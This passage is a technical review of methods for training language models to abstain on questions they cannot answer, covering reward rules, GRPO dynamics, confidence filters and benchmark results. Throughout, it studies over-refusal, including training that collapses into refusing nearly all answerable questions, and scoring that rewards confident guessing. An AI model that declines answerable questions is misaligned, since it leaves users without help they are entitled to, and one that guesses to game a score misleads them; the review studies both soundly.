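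Refusal training handles confident errors less well than borderline ones. CRaFT tends to leave them out of its refusal examples. GeoDe can place a confident error far on the known side of its boundary, where it trains the model to give the reference answer. The model might learn to answer that question correctly, but it gets no practice in refusing similar ones. On unanswerable questions, GeoDe raised Qwen3's refusal rate from 78% to 95% for invented entities but left it at about 68% for false premises about familiar things. The tests included no answerable questions for comparison, but the difference is consistent with a method that makes the model more likely to refuse when it sees unfamiliar names and does little to reduce confident errors.

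## Reinforcement learning: rewarding abstention instead of supplying refusals

In supervised refusal tuning, a developer decides before training which questions the model should decline, whereas in reinforcement learning the developer supplies a scoring rule. During training, the model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the model begins to recall a fact halfway through training, its correct answers start to score higher than "I don't know", and training switches from favouring refusal on that question to favouring an answer. This should reduce the dynamic conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe in supervised tuning.

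Most of the recent studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several responses to one question, and each response *i* gets an advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions have a positive advantage. If the model later gives six right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is about 0.6, so the abstention has a negative advantage.

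### What a scoring rule asks for

The usual argument for such rewards comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that follows their preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore can't lose points, so developers who choose models by accuracy end up favouring models that guess.

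A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, an answer with probability *q* of being right earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

This is positive only if *q* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). To give answering a positive average score only above a confidence of *t*, the developer sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

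More generally, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when *q* exceeds (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong), where each word stands for the reward for that outcome. The table includes TruthRL, a GRPO method that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025.

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
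| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Kang and colleagues | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Kalai and colleagues, *t* = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |

Kalai and colleagues propose their rule for evaluation, and they state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

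The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in the false belief that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. It estimates that answering is worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 points, so it should answer, and it then loses 3. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the preprint, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain, but that argument doesn't apply to errors the model is certain about.

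Reinforcement learning applies the actual penalty, so it can suppress the Chicago answer if that question is in the training set. On new questions, the model can only respond to differences it can detect. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B gave about 71 correct answers for every 29 associated hallucinations. If the model couldn't tell the two apart at all, no penalty would remove the errors and keep the correct answers. A 50% threshold would keep every error, and a 75% threshold would remove every correct answer along with the errors.

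### Rewards for recognising a defective question

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain and explain what information was missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 written examples, then applied GRPO to mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Abstaining on an unanswerable problem earned a reward of 0.3, plus 0.7 if the explanation matched a reference. On answerable problems, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

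Under this rule, the model should guess at any answerable problem it can't solve, because even a wrong answer scores higher than an abstention. The reward therefore trains it to recognise defective questions but discourages it from admitting ignorance.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on two benchmarks not used in training. On Abstain-QA, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, while refusals of answerable ones rose only from 15.3% to 16.8%. By the same bell-curve estimate used for over-refusal, this implies that AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69. On SelfAware, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but the researchers give no refusal rate for answerable ones. So the skill transferred, but the gain was modest on Abstain-QA, the only benchmark with both refusal rates.

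They also compared several ways of training on their own test, which draws on the same sources as the written examples.

| Training of the 3B model | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | Answerable right | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 0.76 |
| Written examples, including ones for the GRPO questions | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% | 0.85 |
| GRPO only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 0.86 |
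| Written examples, then GRPO | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 0.82 |
| The same, with no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% | 0.82 |

Supervised training on the GRPO questions was about as good as reinforcement learning at teaching the model which questions to refuse, but it reduced the number of correct answers. Removing the penalty for needless abstention left the implied AUROC unchanged and made the model refuse more questions of every kind, much as changing the mix of refusals does in supervised tuning.

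### Refusals that depend on an instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B on a mixture that included TriviaQA and mathematics problems, a quarter of them unanswerable. With their main method, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which was not in the training data, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. The share of SimpleQA answers that were right rose from about 4% to 12%. Random refusal would have left that share unchanged, so some of the model's ability to choose which questions to refuse generalised to SimpleQA.

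MiMo learned to abstain early in training. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy began to climb steadily only later. This order makes sense if abstaining uses a signal and a phrase the model already has, whereas answering better requires it to recall or work out more.

When the same researchers removed the refusal instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions was zero, although half of the training prompts had also lacked it.

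A likely explanation is that GRPO can only reward refusals that the model has produced. If the model never abstains without the instruction, training on prompts that lack it has no abstentions to reinforce. Supervised tuning avoids this problem because the developer writes the refusals. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's question.

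### From ignorance to unanswerable questions

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested a different kind of transfer: whether a model trained to abstain when it doesn't know the answer also abstains when nobody could answer the question as asked. They trained on 656 questions that all had answers, many of them beyond the model's knowledge, and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes six kinds of unanswerable question.

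TIAR starts from TruthRL's rewards and adjusts the advantage of abstaining. If *p* is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group, TIAR adds 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each abstention. With two right answers and four wrong ones, *p* is 1/3, so the advantage of each abstention rises by 1/3. When every attempt is right, it falls by 1. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained, for one dataset of each kind.

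| Kind of unanswerable question | R-Tuning | TruthRL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Unclear intent | 90.6% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Out-of-date information | 66.1% | 75.7% | 75.1% |
| Missing context | 60.7% | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| Subjective | 67.7% | 66.5% | 69.7% |
| False premise | 45.6% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

The kind of question made far more difference than the training method, and questions with false premises were again the hardest. The choice of model mattered too. With TIAR, Qwen3-8B abstained on 89.5% of the same false-premise questions.

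Pan and colleagues claim that TIAR has the best balance of precision and recall in five of the six categories, but on the six datasets they report in detail, it leads outright on one with Llama and two with Qwen3. It beats TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to the half expected by chance, and they did each training run only once. The comparison also leaves out the untuned models. Llama may have abstained on many of these questions before any training, so the results don't show how much of the abstention came from transfer.

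### How training collapses into refusing everything

A reasonable penalty can still train a model to refuse everything, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found. Let *p* be the probability that the model attempts a question, controlled by a number *v* through *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If an attempt earns *m* points on average, the reward pushes *v* with a force of

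*p*(1 − *p*) × *m*

Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between the trained model and the original. Its pull back towards the starting value *v*₀ is

*p*(1 − *p*) × β(*v* − *v*₀)

where β sets its strength. Both forces contain *p*(1 − *p*), so both fade to nothing as *p* approaches zero. The anchor fails just when the model has drifted furthest.

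Suppose wrong answers lose 3 points, and the model would get half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. An attempt earns an average of 0.6 on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one, or −0.8 overall. If the questions share some of the weights that control refusal, a general shift towards refusing raises the average score at first, but it also makes the model refuse easy questions. The reward's push towards answering an easy question falls from 0.15 at *p* = 50% to 0.0006 at *p* = 0.1%. The average score has risen from −0.8 to about 0, which looks like progress in the training log, although answering only the easy questions would have earned 0.3.

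Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, which indicates that refusal had generalised from questions the model couldn't answer to ones it could.

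A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before recovering on many of the questions. Che and colleagues built their training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They haven't shown that models that word their refusals freely collapse in the same way.

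The opposite failure follows from the same formula, because *p*(1 − *p*) also approaches 0 as *p* approaches 1. If a model almost never abstains, training does almost nothing to make it start. If attempts also earn points on average, the shared tendency moves towards answering everything, including questions where attempts lose points.

GRPO adds a further problem by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. So where answers are rare, the model trains as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. If a developer wanted a threshold of 75%, training would still push the model to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time. TruthRL and TIAR already use a penalty of 1, so this distortion doesn't affect them. Che and colleagues suggest that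 those methods also avoided the collapse because answering probably earned more reward on average than abstaining in their training data.

Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report a confidence *c*, and to withhold answers below a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. The reward for the confidence is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an accurate estimate of the chance of being right scores best on average. But this reward alone would favour a model that is always wrong and reports 0, which scores 1, over one that is right 20% of the time and reports 0.2, which averages 0.84. The researchers therefore add a larger reward for being right. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. They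 read the confidence from the hidden states with a linear probe, so the model never learned to state it in words.

### Abstention without abstention training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues completely separate answering from abstaining in their method, TAPS. They first use GRPO to train the model only for accuracy, with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A separate confidence estimator then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, which the developer can change at any time. One estimator is a probe on the model's hidden states. Another, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

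The researchers tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They set the threshold so that the share of questions answered matched that of each abstention-trained model. The table gives the average share of those answers that were wrong when using the probe. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method, with rewards that change during training.

| Abstention-trained model | Its error rate | Original model with a filter | TAPS |
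|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The R-Tuning result counts most against refusal tuning, because filtering the original model's answers, without changing its weights, left fewer errors than R-Tuning at the same coverage. TruthRL beat the filter, but mainly because it had become better at answering. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those that a semantic entropy filter on the original model rejected. With a cruder estimator, the average log-probability of the answer, the figure was only 59.5%, so comparing against a weak filter would have made abstention training look better at choosing which questions to decline than it is.

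TAPS only narrowly outperformed TruthRL. It had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead of 1.5 points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and it was slightly worse on the other two models. Its clearer benefit is control over when the model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should move the threshold from 25% to 50% to 75%, yet the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. The cancellation that Che and colleagues describe may partly explain this, since a group with one answer gives the same advantages under all three rewards.

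For short factual questions, a model doesn't seem to need to learn refusal if it has a usable signal of error that an external filter can act on. The filter can also wait until the model has written its answer, when Orgad and colleagues found the signal to be stronger. But someone has to run the filter, and a user who downloads only the weights gets a model trained to answer everything. A probe also needs graded answers to learn from, and probes have transferred poorly between unlike tasks, so whether this approach generalises to unseen errors depends on the probe.

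### Errors from spurious correlations

None of these studies separately tests errors caused by spurious correlations. Liang and colleagues exclude other forms of hallucination from their scope, Che and colleagues sort questions by accuracy, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues report results by dataset.

The nearest case is BBQ, the dataset for unclear intent in TIAR's results. Its questions can prompt a stereotyped guess about a person when the passage doesn't settle the answer. After TIAR training, Llama abstained on 92.4% of the unanswerable ones. However, a model can tell that it should abstain by reading the passage carefully and finding that the evidence is missing. It can't do this when a surname suggests the wrong birthplace and the question contains no other information.

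GRPO may also be poorly suited to these errors. Suppose the model gives the same confident wrong answer in all eight responses. Every reward then equals the average of −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example about when to abstain. TIAR's adjustment doesn't help, because it applies only to abstentions and there are none. Supervised refusal tuning would at least train the model on this question, with "I don't know" as the target.

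Researchers could test this directly with the invented people from Wang, Dong and colleagues. They could replace the written refusals with rewards for abstaining, vary how strongly surnames predict attributes, and record the share of response groups that contain at least one abstention. If that share fell as the correlation grew stronger, the model would be getting the least practice at abstaining where its errors were hardest to detect.

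## Released models: what their abstentions and remaining errors show

A released model's answers show which errors remain after whatever abstention training its developer chose, but not what refusal tuning contributed. Outsiders can't test the same model without that tuning, and developers seldom disclose how they train abstention, though Google briefly mentions refusal data for Gemma 2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports abstention results, but its section on training describes post-training only as making the model an assistant that follows the values in Anthropic's published constitution. On factual questions without search tools, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If that score is right answers minus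 wrong ones, the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out. The change looks like a lower threshold for answering, although Mythos 5.1 may also know different facts.

### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a regularly updated test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The developers chose questions that were hard for leading models, so error rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

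The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 39% of questions right. Of the other 61%, GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly and Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly (their hallucination rates), so GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%. Grok 4 made fewer errors because it abstained or gave partly right answers more often.

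The same shares can be worked out for other models from their net scores (right minus wrong). In the table, the Gemini 3 Pro figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the GPT-5.5 figures from results that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026, and the figures for the last two models from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The words in brackets are reasoning settings, and rounding affects some totals.

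| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

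Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current test, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 against Fable's 46. Carbon's rate of wrong answers is about 17 points lower than Fable's, and its rate of right answers is 9 points lower. On these figures, Fable is more useful if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and otherwise Carbon is.

These totals don't show which model is more selective, because the two models answer different shares of the questions. Carbon may be declining many questions it could answer. But Fable could not match Carbon's results by withholding answers at random. It would have to withhold about 27 more answers per 100 questions, and about two-thirds of those answers would have to be wrong, while only a quarter of all its answers are wrong.

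The hallucination rate alone doesn't measure how much a model knows. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the Artificial Analysis results, at 1%, though it has only about a billion parameters and presumably knew few of the answers. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Argon was not among the top three by net score, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and it must have abstained or answered only partly on about half the questions.

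A model can also raise its net score while becoming less cautious. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Google's results changed most. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, wrong answers fell by about 35 points, right answers rose by about 6, and abstentions and partly right answers together rose by about 30. The later test was harder for most models because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that leading models had mastered. Most of the fall in errors must therefore come from the newer model declining to answer more often, across a wide range of subjects. We can't tell from the scores whether Google achieved this with written refusals, rewards for abstaining or something else.

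As with CASAL's remaining errors, any kind of error on which Carbon never abstains can account for at most about 5% of the questions on this test. The limit could be higher for questions about people, which may invite misleading associations more often than questions about statutes and software do.

### Questions with no good answer

AA-Omniscience tests whether models decline when they lack a fact, while *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they notice that a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench*, which Pan and colleagues later used to test TIAR, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. The questions are of six kinds, including those with false premises and those with missing context. A question with missing context might ask for a dog's dose of a drug at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. The researchers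 made three of the datasets by deleting the context from mathematics and science problems.

The study tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, counting caveats and statements of uncertainty as abstention, and its classifications were correct for 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Models abstained on nearly every question in one set of known unknowns and on almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made almost no difference to abstention on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

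Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models their developers had built them from. The share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made the models more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

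Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint of the models after each training stage. Supervised tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning for verifiably correct answers then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness interferes with handling uncertainty, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring by accuracy alone.

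Supervised tuning sharply reduced Tülu's abstention on unanswerable questions with missing context. The researchers suggest that its training data contained few such prompts. If so, improvement on other unanswerable questions did not carry over to these.

The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

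Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty seems too strong, given one of their own results. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more unanswerable questions, with little drop in the share of abstentions that were right. The models could therefore recognise many of these questions when told to look for them. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience also show that a model with a high reasoning setting can abstain often, although that benchmark tests missing knowledge, not defective questions.

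### Confident errors and Wikipedia co-occurrence

Wang and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment that linked invented people's surnames to their attributes. They also tested four released models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on SimpleQA to look for errors caused by spurious correlations. Nobody outside the developers can measure the correlations in these models' training data, so the researchers used Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data.

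They asked each model every question ten times and took its most common answer. They then extracted the entities, such as people and organisations, from the question and the answer, and measured how often the two sets appeared in the same articles:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

They sorted the questions into five groups by J. As J rose, models rated their confidence higher on a scale from 1 to 5, and more of their ten answers agreed. Methods for detecting errors in GPT-OSS and Qwen3, including measures of output probabilities and linear probes on hidden states, became steadily less accurate. In the group with the highest J, most were barely better than chance.

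In one example, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

| Value of J | With "computer scientist" | With "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| ACM, the wrong answer | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy, the right answer | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

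The wrong answer is about eight times as strongly linked to the profession as the right one. Wang and colleagues suggest that this general link overrode a specific fact that the model had very likely seen in training. If so, the error is hard to place in the categories of Cheang and colleagues, who measured how much an answer depended on the person's name. The model might still answer "ACM" with the name hidden, because "computer scientist" would remain. Their method could then class a confident error caused by a misleading association as an unassociated error.

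Co-occurrence probably also reflects how well known the subject is. If a person appears in 5 articles and a society in 5,000, J can't exceed 5/5,000, or 0.001, even if all 5 articles mention both. Questions that pair obscure people with famous institutions therefore tend to fall into the low groups. The link isn't exact, since an obscure person and an equally obscure village that always appear together would have a J of 1.

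Popularity alone could produce the same pattern. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, the errors that were hard to detect were concentrated on well-known people, and Wang and colleagues report no control for popularity in this analysis. Their synthetic experiment is better evidence that correlation itself makes errors hard to detect, because all the people in the training data appeared about equally often.

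A better test would hold the subject fixed and compare J for the wrong answer with J for the right one, as in the ACM example. If a spurious correlation is behind the error, J should be higher for the wrong answer. Without this comparison, a high J for the model's answer could mean only that the question concerns two things that are really connected, and the model may well be right.

Abstentions could also have affected the results. The researchers labelled every response that disagreed with the reference answer as a hallucination. Unless they removed replies such as "I don't know", these would count as errors with a J of zero, since they name no entity. This would make the group with the lowest J look easier for detectors than it is.

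### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found no such response in smaller open models. The preprint tested 12 main checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some other models with up to 32 billion. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, abstaining earns *t* points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*.

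The table below shows the share of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained. In half of the conditions, Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

| Model | No added line, *t* = 0.5 | No added line, *t* = 0.9 | Added line, *t* = 0.5 | Added line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
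| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The added line changed abstention far more than the threshold did. Without it, models abstained slightly less under the stricter rule. On 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for one checkpoint, the model declined at one threshold yet answered at a stricter one. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right, but the threshold barely affected their decisions about their own answers.

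The added line made models selective but also caused extreme over-refusal. At *t* = 0.5, the 12 checkpoints answered 7% of questions and got 82% of those right, so they answered about 6% of all questions correctly. When Moon told them never to abstain, they answered about 47% correctly.

Moon also tried a filter outside the model, based on the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be true. Moon adjusted this estimate to match how often such answers had been right on graded questions. At the same threshold, this system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. But the adjustment transferred poorly from TriviaQA to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. On PopQA, at a threshold of 0.75, the filter scored worse than abstaining on every question.

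Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to answer or abstain according to a threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The tuned model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this ordering, though Moon ran that version only once. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than always abstaining would at 0.75, a threshold it had not been trained on.

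In OLMo 3, the learned abstention also depended on how the prompt was worded. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% to 94%. The version trained on four thresholds also went back to answering 93%. The questions and the scoring rule had not changed, so a test that used only the training prompt would have missed this failure.
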